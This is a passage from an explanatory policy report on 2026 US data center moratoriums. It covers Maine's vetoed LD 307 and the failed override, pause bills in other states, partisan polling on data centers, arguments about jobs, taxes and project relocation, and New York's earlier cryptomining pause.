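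Some members of the energy committee had backed a version that might have resolved the dispute. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* had the same threshold and end date but let the Public Utilities Commission exempt individual projects. To qualify, a developer already needed control of the site and written confirmation from the utility that it could supply the power without grid upgrades paid for by other customers. The commission also had to find that the project would not materially raise other customers' grid costs or harm local water supplies. The Jay project might have qualified, but McDonald would have had to prove claims that Mills later accepted without proof.

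The House chose the version without exemptions on March 26, by 80 votes to 62. On April 6 it rejected another amendment, which would have exempted the Jay project, by 115 votes to 29. A majority that large must have included many members of both parties, who may have had opposite reasons. Representative Ambureen Rana, a Democrat, later argued that exempting particular projects would not work because their effects could spread beyond town lines. Republicans who opposed any pause had little reason to remove the governor's main objection to the bill.

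### The veto and the failed override

The bill nearly stalled over the council's $95,000 budget. *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026) reported final approval on April 9, but the Senate set the bill aside that day with other measures that needed state money. Legislators then made the utilities commission responsible for the cost and voted again on April 14. The House passed the bill 79 to 62, and the Senate passed it 21 to 13 (Maine Senate, *Roll Call #955*, 2026).

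Most Democrats voted for the pause and most Republicans voted against it, though some House Republicans supported it, according to Route Fifty's *Maine is set to ban data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) described Democratic support as nearly unanimous. Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill despite that support.

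In her letter of April 24, she wrote that she "would have signed this bill" with an exemption for Jay, and mentioned letters of support for the project from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. She did not dispute the case for a pause, and cited the effects of very large data centers in other states on the environment and electricity rates.

On April 29, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the 92 needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Industrial Info described the vote as mostly along party lines. Representative Tracy Quint, a Republican, was an exception. She voted to override even though she said both parties had failed the state by rejecting the Jay exemption. Kail's *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* also reports a Senate vote of 20 to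 11 to sustain the veto, but the bill's official history does not list one, and the House vote had already killed the bill.

Sachs challenged the governor's account of the project during the debate. She said that some of its permits were for an earlier plan without a data center, that others had not been issued, and that nobody had given her committee evidence for the promises about water and energy. Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*, also quotes her as saying that town officials heard about the data center only after she introduced her bill. Mills had written that the town spent two years working on it. Both may be partly right if the town had been working on redeveloping the mill before the developer settled on a data center.

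The letters from Jay are also weaker evidence than they first seemed. In July, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on emails showing that the developer had asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for a veto. The writers may still have wanted the project, but not all of them wrote unprompted.

### Maine after the veto

On the day the override failed, Mills created a 15-member advisory council by executive order and asked for its recommendations by January 29, 2027. This kept the study from LD 307 without the pause that would have held back new projects until legislators could use the findings. The state also enacted LD 713, which makes new data centers ineligible for a property tax exemption on business equipment and for Dirigo, a state business incentive program.

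Towns then adopted their own restrictions. O'Connor (2026) reports in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* that voters in eight towns approved bans by wide margins on November 3. These included a permanent ban in North Berwick and a ban in Wiscasset, where an earlier proposal had failed.

The Jay project had meanwhile stalled. Valigra (2026) reports in *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* that its owner filed new permit applications in November to restart it. The applications lend some support to Sachs's doubts about how ready the project was in April. Valigra describes it as an AI data center, although McDonald told the Sun Journal in the spring that it was very different from the huge developments that power AI.

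The owner will probably face a less sympathetic governor. As a candidate, Hannah Pingree, a Democrat and former House speaker, called the veto "unfortunate," according to the Midcoast Villager's *Democratic Governor Candidates Break with Mills on Data Centers*. A day after the owner filed the applications, Pingree, by then governor-elect, said that Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

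Mills's council published draft recommendations in the first week of December. The council said Maine needed thorough protections and invited public comments on its environmental, energy and economic proposals (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The proposed rules would take away several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

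Two Democrats who supported LD 307, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Senator-elect Sophie Warren, have announced a plan to regulate data centers in the new legislature (Butts, 2026, in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*).

### The bills in other states

The main terms of statewide pause bills are known for seven other states. The table combines lists from Reuters, the Rockefeller Institute of Government and ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026).

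| State and bill | Size covered | When the pause would have ended | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota SB 232 | 50 MW or more | June 30, 2027 | Died |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | Any | One year after taking effect | Died |
| Wisconsin SB 1061 / AB 1099 | 100 MW or more | When the legislature passed certain rules | Died |
| Minnesota HF 4888 / SF 4298 | 100 MW or more | A year after a utility commission report, and no earlier than July 2027 | Died |
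| Michigan HB 5594 / HB 5595 | Any | April 2027 | In committee in mid-June |
| South Carolina H 5526 | 5 MW or more | When the legislature adopted a system of oversight | Introduced by June 8 |
| Pennsylvania HB 2533 | 25 MW or more | After three years | Introduced by June 8 |

South Carolina also had H 5286, which would have stopped state and local approvals and incentives until January 1, 2028. The state's two bills differ too much in their terms to be the same bill, though some lists include only one of them. ION Analytics also lists North Carolina's HB 1189, which was in committee in mid-June, and Missouri's HB 3369, which applied only to St. Louis and died.

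Wisconsin's legislature, like Maryland's, could have ended its state's proposed pause only by passing another law. Wisconsin's law would have had to include measures such as a statewide planning authority and a ban on making households pay for data centers' energy and water. The bill would have banned operating data centers rather than building them, and the Rockefeller Institute says it would have applied to existing facilities. If so, it would have been much more disruptive than a pause on new permits.

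Michigan's pause had become nearly pointless by December. If legislators passed it at the end of the year, it would last about three months.

### South Dakota leaves the decision to local governments

South Dakota's legislature considered two bills for one-year pauses, SB 232 and HB 1301. HB 1301 also dealt with how to divide the costs and risks of supplying data centers. Its sponsor, a Democrat, presented it as a way to plan rather than to block growth. One of the two bills failed in a Senate committee after power plant owners and data center developers opposed it, according to WBUR (2026). The governor also objected, saying local governments should do the planning and a statewide pause would hold back towns that wanted a data center.

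Legislators instead passed SB 135, which bars the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centers. MultiState (2026) describes this as giving localities the power to pause data centers, but SB 135 was a separate bill, not an amended version of either pause bill.

The law helps residents only if their local officials share their concerns. It would not help people like those in Goochland County, Virginia, who wanted the state to stop their own supervisors from approving data centers. A local pause also cannot protect a town's residents from the cost of a data center that the next county approves. SB 135 addresses that problem separately, with protections against higher electricity costs and utility shortages caused by data centers.

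Florida took a similar approach in May. Its SB 484 preserves local governments' power to set stricter standards or refuse projects, and bars utilities from passing data center costs on to households and small businesses.

### Pauses on tax breaks

ION Analytics counted seven governors, four Democrats and three Republicans, who had taken executive action on data centers by mid-June. None of these actions stopped construction. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced a two-year pause on state tax incentives from July 1. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, asked a state board to stop considering new requests for tax exemptions while legislators studied the subject. Arizona's budget paused data center tax credits for three years.

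These measures make building more expensive but do not prohibit it, though lists of "moratoriums" sometimes include them. For Michigan, for example, Reuters lists a House resolution calling for a pause on incentives, not the two bills that would have stopped permits.

In Ohio, residents also began collecting signatures for a statewide ballot measure to ban hyperscale data centers permanently. WBUR reported in April that they needed more than 400,000 by July 1 to put the measure to voters in November.

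### New Mexico and Washington prepare for 2027

Plans for pauses elsewhere followed New York's executive order in July. In New Mexico, Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat from Mesilla, had already discussed a pause bill for the 2027 session that month (Davis, 2026, in *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*).

In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson announced on November 30 that he would seek regulation instead of a pause. He wants "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the entire United States" and an end to what he called the last tax break for data centers, worth $25 million a year. Two Democratic legislators, Representative Beth Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt, are preparing the bill. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that they are discussing rules to keep data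 centers from raising other customers' rates, stricter water standards, and a ban on secrecy agreements with public agencies.

A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wants the state to go further and stop all new data center construction for three years. Even the regulations may be hard to pass, because a similar measure, House Bill 2515, failed in the Senate in 2026 after heavy lobbying by technology companies, including Amazon and Microsoft.

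## Why opposition crossed party lines

By mid-2026, most Democrats and most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area. Democrats were more likely to oppose one and felt more strongly about it. But Republican voters were often more willing to pause construction than Republican legislators.

### Polls about a data center nearby

From March 2 to 18, the polling company Gallup asked US adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed and 27 percent in favor, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Fifty-six percent of Democrats, 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans strongly opposed a data center. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*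 puts total Republican opposition, including those less strongly opposed, above 60 percent.

The level of opposition varies widely with the wording of the poll question. Gallup's question mentions AI and offers no neutral answer. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center let its 1,320 respondents say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area. A quarter did, and 61 percent were opposed, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found 34 percent opposed to a data center near their home and 38 percent in favor, as Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported. In a survey published by Napolitan News (2026), 49 percent favored a data center in their community after hearing a simple description of what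 data centers do.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions found opposition rising. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that the share of Americans opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. Annenberg measured a 12-point rise between early spring and midsummer. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported that opposition among likely voters rose from 52 percent in July to 57 percent in mid-November. Opinions that change this fast may not be firmly held. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* also reported that few people said they knew a lot about data centers.

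Democrats turned against data centers faster than Republicans did. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported that in July, 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters. But Republicans also turned against them. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that 47 percent of Republican-leaning voters favored local construction in December 2025. By April, 53 to 55 percent of Republicans were opposed. In an August poll cited by TechRadar (2026), opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 63 among rural voters and 75 among Democrats.

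### Polls about a pause

Someone can oppose a nearby data center without wanting a statewide pause. A farmer, for example, may not want one on the next property but still prefer that the county decide. It is also common to support a pause while being willing to live near a data center. In Milltown's survey of 6,872 registered voters, 49 percent supported a pause and 16 percent opposed it, even though slightly more people would accept a data center near their home than reject one.

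Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) found in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that about a tenth of the people they surveyed supported both some kind of ban and a data center in their own county. They attribute this to confusion, though some people may have meant that they would accept a data center if no ban passed.

Pollsters in three states asked directly about a pause. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) covers Wisconsin, and the public broadcaster OPB (2026) reported on Oregon. In New York, the Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters whether the pause their legislature had just passed would be good or bad for the state. The table compares the answers with two polls about building data centers nearby, including a Texas survey that Henson (2026) analyzes in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns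 with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*.

| Source | Place | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | US | Opposes new data centers nearby | 61% | 69% | 54% |
| Henson | Texas | Opposes one in the community | 56% | 71% | 44% |
| WisBusiness | Wisconsin | Favors a one-year construction ban | 67% | 83% | 53% |
| OPB | Oregon | Favors temporarily blocking AI data centers | 66% | 77% | 51% |
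| Siena Research Institute | New York | Says a one-year pause on permits is good for the state | 46% | 53% | 40% |

The 13-point gap between the parties in New York was small for that state. Siena also found a 36-point gap on a ban on masks for law enforcement officers, which the legislature had passed in the same session. Only 27 percent of Republicans called the data center pause bad, but 15 Republican senators had voted against it and only a few for it. Support was about the same upstate, where most of the large projects would go, as in New York City. The pause was supported by 58 percent of union households and 42 percent of other households, although construction unions have been among the main opponents of pauses.

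Support for a pause falls when people can choose an alternative. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that works on AI policy, asked voters to choose between clear rules and a moratorium on all new data centers. Fifty-seven percent chose the rules and 23 percent the moratorium. The wording favored the rules, which came with community input and protection against higher bills, while the moratorium had no end date. Still, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide pauses weakened if companies committed to paying electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm.

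In a New Jersey poll sponsored by a union of operating engineers, whose members run heavy construction machinery, 65 percent of voters favored a pause until the state built more power plants (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). Maryland's HB 120 has a similar condition.

### Complaints that need no party

Clark and colleagues asked people to name their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45 percent chose electricity use, 27 percent water use, 12 percent groundwater contamination and 5 percent noise. Electricity bills rise for Republicans and Democrats alike, although data centers account for less of the recent increase than many people believe.

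Expectations about quality of life may shape most people's views of data centers more than concern about electricity bills does. In November 2025, the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans how a large new facility would affect their area. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. That difference shrank by about half once he accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. According to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But "quality of life" is so broad that people who already disliked the idea of a data center may simply have said it would make life worse.

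Claims about water are often exaggerated. Data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, triple the 2014 figure, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 47 million gallons a day, or roughly two cups per American. Supporters of pauses in Vermont and Maryland warned of sites using 5 million gallons a day, but just over nine such sites would have used the entire national total.

The figure given in Vermont for a typical data center, 300,000 gallons a day, looks too high for an average. About 155 sites using that much water would reach the national total for data centers, and northern Virginia alone has more than 200 sites. Part of the discrepancy may arise because a data center can return some of the water it draws, and only the rest counts as consumed.

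National totals matter less to a town with a weak water supply, or to one like Lysander, New York, where a single project might use more water than the whole town does now. Demand is also growing. Fortune reports that AI's water use in 2030 could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans, or 2 to 3 percent of the population. Some of the opposition may depend on the cooling system. The Rainey Center found that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centers recycle water.

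Few people mention noise in national polls because it affects only those who live close by. In open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A hum about as loud as conversation at 500 feet (60 decibels) would be about as loud as a quiet library a mile away (about 40 decibels). Hills and wind can change this, and low tones carry farther than high ones. A data center is therefore unlikely to disturb a whole town, but its nearest neighbors may hear cooling fans day and night.

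Diesel generators add exhaust and noise, mostly during tests and power cuts. The Massena project in New York would have 316 of them. Large data centers also need a lot of space. Massena's three buildings would have 1.45 million square feet of floor space, or about 33 acres, and the Rockefeller Institute of Government notes that the smallest would be about twice the size of the nearest Walmart. Residents who might accept a data center in an old industrial zone often object to one on farmland.

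Secrecy agreements and tax breaks make people distrust the officials who approve projects. In ARI's poll of 2,202 registered voters, 80 percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities in data center negotiations.

### Where the reasons differ

Opposition to local data centers varies more with concern about the environment than with concern about energy. In Gallup's survey, 78 percent of people worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who were not. The gap was only 8 points between people who worried about the cost and availability of energy and those who did not. Democrats tend to be more concerned about the environment and climate, which helps explain why more of them are strongly opposed.

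Progressives also object to the power of large technology companies, and some on the right share their hostility. According to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, both attack AI as a threat to working people.

Republican opposition is more often about location. In Change Research's April poll, roughly half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, but more than half opposed building them locally. Fewer than a quarter of Democrats supported building them even nationally.

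The rural land that developers want is often in Republican areas. In Texas, 62 percent of rural residents opposed a data center in their community, compared with 45 percent of urban residents. The state's Republicans were divided, with 52 percent of men supporting a local data center and 50 percent of women opposing one.

Conservatives can appeal to property rights on either side. A landowner can claim the right to sell to a developer, and a neighbor can object that the project will lower a home's value. Local control is also a reason to oppose both data centers and statewide pauses. Perth, a town in heavily Republican Fulton County, New York, adopted a one-year pause partly because its supervisor wanted to keep decisions local. On June 1, St. Lawrence County, where the Massena project is planned, passed a resolution affirming local authority and urging its towns to consider pauses, but the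 county did not adopt one itself.

Distrust of subsidies brings the parties closer together. Republican state senators Kendal Sacchieri of Oklahoma and Matt Brass of Georgia wanted to cut tax breaks that many Democrats also opposed. Conservatives can object that the government is favoring one industry, and progressives that public services lose revenue.

### How much of the opposition is about AI

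Only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home. Most were therefore reacting to something other than personal experience, such as news reports, fear of a future project or unease about AI.

In Texas, rural residents and Democrats were among the groups most opposed to data centers and most pessimistic about AI. For example, 55 percent of rural Texans expected AI to harm the economy, compared with 36 percent of urban Texans. Henson thinks this pessimism probably adds to the opposition. But the pollsters did not ask people why they opposed data centers, and rural Texans are also more likely to face a project nearby.

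In a more direct test, researchers at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the results suggest that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the other facilities but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry.

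Ansolabehere's November 2025 survey had led him to the opposite conclusion, that people judged data centers like other big industrial projects. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Both findings may be right, because his survey came before most of the rise in opposition.

General opinion of AI did not worsen while opposition to data centers rose 12 points, at least between Annenberg's two surveys. The share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about it than light users but opposed local data centers just as often. A growing dislike of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition, though people may have begun to connect data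 centers with fears they already had.

Concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). This suggests that more people had started to see AI as something that uses land, water and power.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) also reported that opposition fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when pollsters attached AI safety rules to a proposed data center. Such rules would not address noise or water, so the result suggests concern about AI itself. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people may respond well to almost any promise of safeguards.

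When Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI. This suggests that unease about AI adds to the opposition but is seldom the main reason people give.

### Local fights and nearly 500 local pauses

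More than 350 residents came to the Lysander town board's May 7 meeting to oppose the proposed 120-acre data center campus. The board voted unanimously for its six-month pause.

Residents had less success in Box Elder County, Utah, which votes heavily Republican. Three days before the Lysander vote, protesters gathered in Tremonton ahead of a county commission meeting on whether to approve a large data center, according to Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026). Clark and colleagues wrote later that month that officials in Utah had approved the largest data center ever, apparently the same project.

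The city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 on November 9 to extend the city's pause, according to Greenwood (2026) in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Until the pause ends, the city will not accept applications to rezone land for data centers or to build or expand them.

By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). At the end of June, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) had counted more than 300 since 2023, concentrated in the Midwest and South. If both counts used the same criteria, local governments adopted about two restrictions a day over the summer. The total is still little more than 1 percent of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns.

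Most of these restrictions have not stopped a project. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2,300 MW, compared with 38,000 MW due to open in 2027. One reason is that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new data centers are planned elsewhere (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Opponents can also defeat projects without a ban, by persuading officials to refuse a rezoning or a developer to withdraw. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 canceled projects since 2021, though opposition may not have caused every cancellation.

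### National politicians and the November elections

After calling for a national halt, Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version. Neither has become law. In a March survey by Clark and colleagues, 35 percent of people supported a national ban, 20 percent opposed it and 45 percent were unsure.

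Congress came closer to passing a much milder bill, which would have asked states to consider acting to stop data centers from raising electricity bills. The House passed it in September, but it failed in the Senate, according to Politico. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was among the Republicans who backed it. In August, the party's Senate campaign committee had warned the industry that Husted could lose his seat because of anger about data centers.

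Trump wants data centers built quickly so that the United States can win the AI race. His administration's main response to anger over electricity bills was the voluntary pledge that technology companies made in March. In the Rainey Center's polling, only 15 percent of voters thought the pledge was enough, and 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding.

TechRadar reported that Trump attacked communities that block data centers, accusing them of choosing poverty. In late October he softened his tone and urged developers to pay communities a "dividend." He wrote that unpopular projects had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck."

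Some Republican candidates went further than Trump. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, said in August that he supported a pause. Stacy Garrity, the party's candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, had publicly supported data centers before calling for a statewide pause on all development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Her opponent, Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro, had also changed position, and one Republican voter complained to the newspaper that Shapiro "goes where the wind blows."

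Republicans stood to gain less than Democrats from opposing data centers. In Politico's October poll, 47 percent of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, while 36 percent said the same of a Republican. Campaigns in close races for Congress and governor ran 579 ads that mentioned data centers. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them.

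Local ballot measures put the issue to voters without party labels. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted at least 50 measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026, and voters had decided 47 of them by November 4. In 46, they adopted restrictions or rejected proposals that would have encouraged construction, Greenwood reports. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organized, so their results probably overstate opposition nationwide. But such a lopsided record suggests that many people who tell pollsters they oppose data centers also vote that way.

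## Objections to a statewide pause and the replies

Many voters dislike data centers, but a statewide pause isn't necessarily the right response. Opponents of a pause raise several objections, some of which weaken others. They say it would reduce jobs and tax revenue, send projects to other states, and take decisions away from towns. They also say it would slow the United States in its competition with China, and that it is unnecessary because states can write rules while construction continues.

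### Jobs and taxes

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has told its members nationwide to campaign against pause bills because they "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs," Plautz (2026) reported in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. In Maine, unions supported LD 307 while it was only a study and withdrew their support when legislators added the pause. New York's building trades council, which represents 200,000 workers, praised the labor standards in the June act but opposed it because of the pause, Newsday reported.

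The usual reply is that few of the jobs last. Georgia Recorder reported that, according to a state audit, a data center employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and typically fewer than 50 once it opens. The 1,500 figure originally came from Virginia, where company representatives gave it to the state's legislative audit commission (JLARC) for its 2024 study, *Data Centers in Virginia*. They were describing a 250,000-square-foot building that takes 12 to 18 months to build and then has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors.

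Georgia's numbers are similar. Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, the study behind the audit, that the state's data centers had 1,873 permanent employees in 2025, about 30 for each of the 63 centers then operating. Builders employed 15,809 people on data center projects that year, at an average wage of about $78,000.

Temporary work still matters to the people who do it. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs." How much workers would lose in a pause depends on whether developers delay their projects or move them out of state, and on what other work is available. Levy (2026) reported in May that unions were scrambling to recruit apprentices for data center projects around the country. That suggests many workers could find another job during a pause, though perhaps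 far from home. Unions outside construction have less reason to object, and some of their members see AI as a threat to their own jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

A correction to the Georgia audit has caused confusion about how many jobs are at stake. In December 2025, the auditors reported 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 from operations, including jobs at suppliers and those supported by workers' spending. In January they cut the figures to 8,505 and 1,641. The lower figures count only the 30 percent of jobs that Justice and Shepherd credit to the state's sales-tax exemption, but GPB's *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production* (2026) presented them as the actual number of jobs data centers had produced. The higher figures cover all data center activity, so they better indicate how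 many jobs the state could eventually lose in a long halt. It would lose far fewer in a short pause, because most bills let projects with permits continue.

Georgia's tax exemption for data centers is expensive. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) shows that in fiscal 2025 the state got back $41.5 million in taxes from the activity the exemption attracted, about 9 cents for each dollar it gave up. Justice and Shepherd calculated that spending the lost revenue on public services would have supported about 10,400 jobs, slightly more than the exemption did, although the exemption added about twice as much to the state's economy as that spending would have.

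These figures are a reason to end the sales tax exemption, but they do little to justify a pause. A state that stops a project does not collect the sales tax it would have waived on that project's servers. Ending the exemption would bring in tax from the data centers that would have been built there without it.

Local governments may have more to lose. The auditors describe a typical three-building complex near Atlanta that is worth more than $2 billion and would pay $27.8 million in local property tax after abatements. In five Virginia localities with established data center markets, JLARC found that the industry provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. A one-year pause would delay such revenue by about a year if the developer waited, but the town would lose all of it if the developer left.

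### Would projects move, and would bills fall?

Some opponents expect developers to build in other states instead. Patrick Woodcock, head of the Maine State Chamber of Commerce, wrote that LD 307 "would make Maine an outlier" and hurt its ability to compete, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. In *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, a letter from IBEW Local 43, an electrical workers' union in central New York, Alan Marzullo argued that data centers would go to states that have weaker environmental standards and burn more fossil fuel.

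Justice and Shepherd found that companies choose sites mainly for the price and availability of electricity and consider tax breaks late in the process. This helps explain why most of Georgia's data centers would have come without the state's tax exemption. A pause is a much stronger deterrent than a lost tax break because it rules out a site for as long as it lasts. Even so, a developer who already faces a wait of several years for power may lose little by staying.

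A project's departure can benefit the state's electricity customers, depending on where it goes. New York has its own grid operator, so a data center that moves from Buffalo to Ohio no longer adds to New York's peak demand. One that moves from Maryland to Ohio stays on the same regional grid, PJM, so Maryland customers would avoid only the cost of new local equipment.

The size of the state's market matters too. Suppose developers plan 10,000 MW of data centers in a region that shares one wholesale market, with 200 MW in a small state and 4,000 MW in a large one. If either state paused and half of its projects moved elsewhere in the region, the effects would be very different:

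| State that pauses | Planned there | Moves within the region | Cut in regional growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW (1%) |
| Large | 4,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW (20%) |

Only the large state's pause would be likely to affect wholesale prices noticeably. Customers across the region would share the savings, while the large state alone would give up the construction work and tax revenue. A state acting in its own interest therefore has less reason to pause than the region as a whole does.

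Vermont and Virginia are close to these two extremes. Vermont had no proposed project large enough for its bill to stop, so a pause would have done little harm or good there. Northern Virginia has a quarter of all reported data center capacity in the Americas. A two-year pause in Virginia would postpone some of the rise in household electricity bills that JLARC forecast, but to prevent the rise, the state would have to change how it divides costs or limits growth.

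Developers would have fewer places to go if more states paused new data centers. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that after Hochul's order, the industry feared Democrats elsewhere would add restrictions. A pause can also cause a rush before it starts and after it ends. Marzullo warned that developers would hurry projects through before a ban began, and the law firm Thompson Hine expects delayed projects to crowd New York's grid queue once permitting resumes.

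### Could states write the rules without stopping construction?

Marzullo argued that New York could use its existing environmental reviews, zoning and utility oversight to make data centers pay their costs. The New York Building Congress accepted that the state needed guardrails but called a blanket moratorium "the wrong tool" (*Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026).

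States can write such rules while building continues, as Oklahoma and Maryland did in 2026. Virginia's 14-year contracts require large data centers to pay for at least 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserve, according to George Mason University (2026). In the spring, MultiState counted 27 states advancing bills to make data centers cover their energy costs, and California, Ohio and Utah had already enacted laws.

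The best reply is that rules can come too late to affect decisions that are hard to reverse, especially where to build. Oklahoma's new law gave the residents of Amber no way to stop the project there.

Groups that say they prefer rules to a pause may also oppose bills that would set those rules. In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to a regulation bill to win over labor groups, but they still opposed it, and she withdrew it in May. Plautz reported that union opposition also helped defeat regulatory bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

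A pause could change the bargaining over data center rules, as HB 120 might have in Maryland, but only if it lasts until those rules exist. If it ends on a fixed date, opponents of regulation can wait for it to expire.

### What happened when New York paused cryptocurrency mining

New York's 2022 law on "proof-of-work" mining is a useful test of whether a pause gives a state time to study an industry. In this type of mining, computers compete to solve puzzles and earn digital coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so mining uses a lot of electricity.

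The text published by the New York State Senate barred the Department of Environmental Conservation for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that directly supplied cryptocurrency mines, and from renewing permits if doing so would let a mine use more electricity. The ban did not cover mines that bought all their power from the grid or applications filed before the law took effect.

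The state's two existing plants of this kind, Greenidge in Dresden and Digihost in North Tonawanda, could keep operating. New ones were unlikely even without a ban because the market was poor, according to *New York's cryptomining law spotlights industry's massive energy use* (2022). The pause therefore provides little evidence about the economic cost of stopping a growing industry.

The study was late. The law required the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to finish it by November 22, 2023, but the department was still taking comments on its scope until February 2024. In October 2024, Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) warned that the state still had no study. The pause ended on November 22, 2024, and the DEC published a draft in May 2025, 18 months after the final version was due. In October 2025, environmental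 groups were still urging the department to finish the study, according to Reinvent Albany (2025).

The draft's evidence was also thin. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the DEC found public information on 11 mining operations, which did not have to report their electricity demand. The department assumed that all of them used proof of work and ran at full capacity, and estimated that they emitted 3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The draft's policy options ranged from disclosure rules to a ban. Legislators could have required disclosure in 2022, with or without a pause, and this would have given the department better data.

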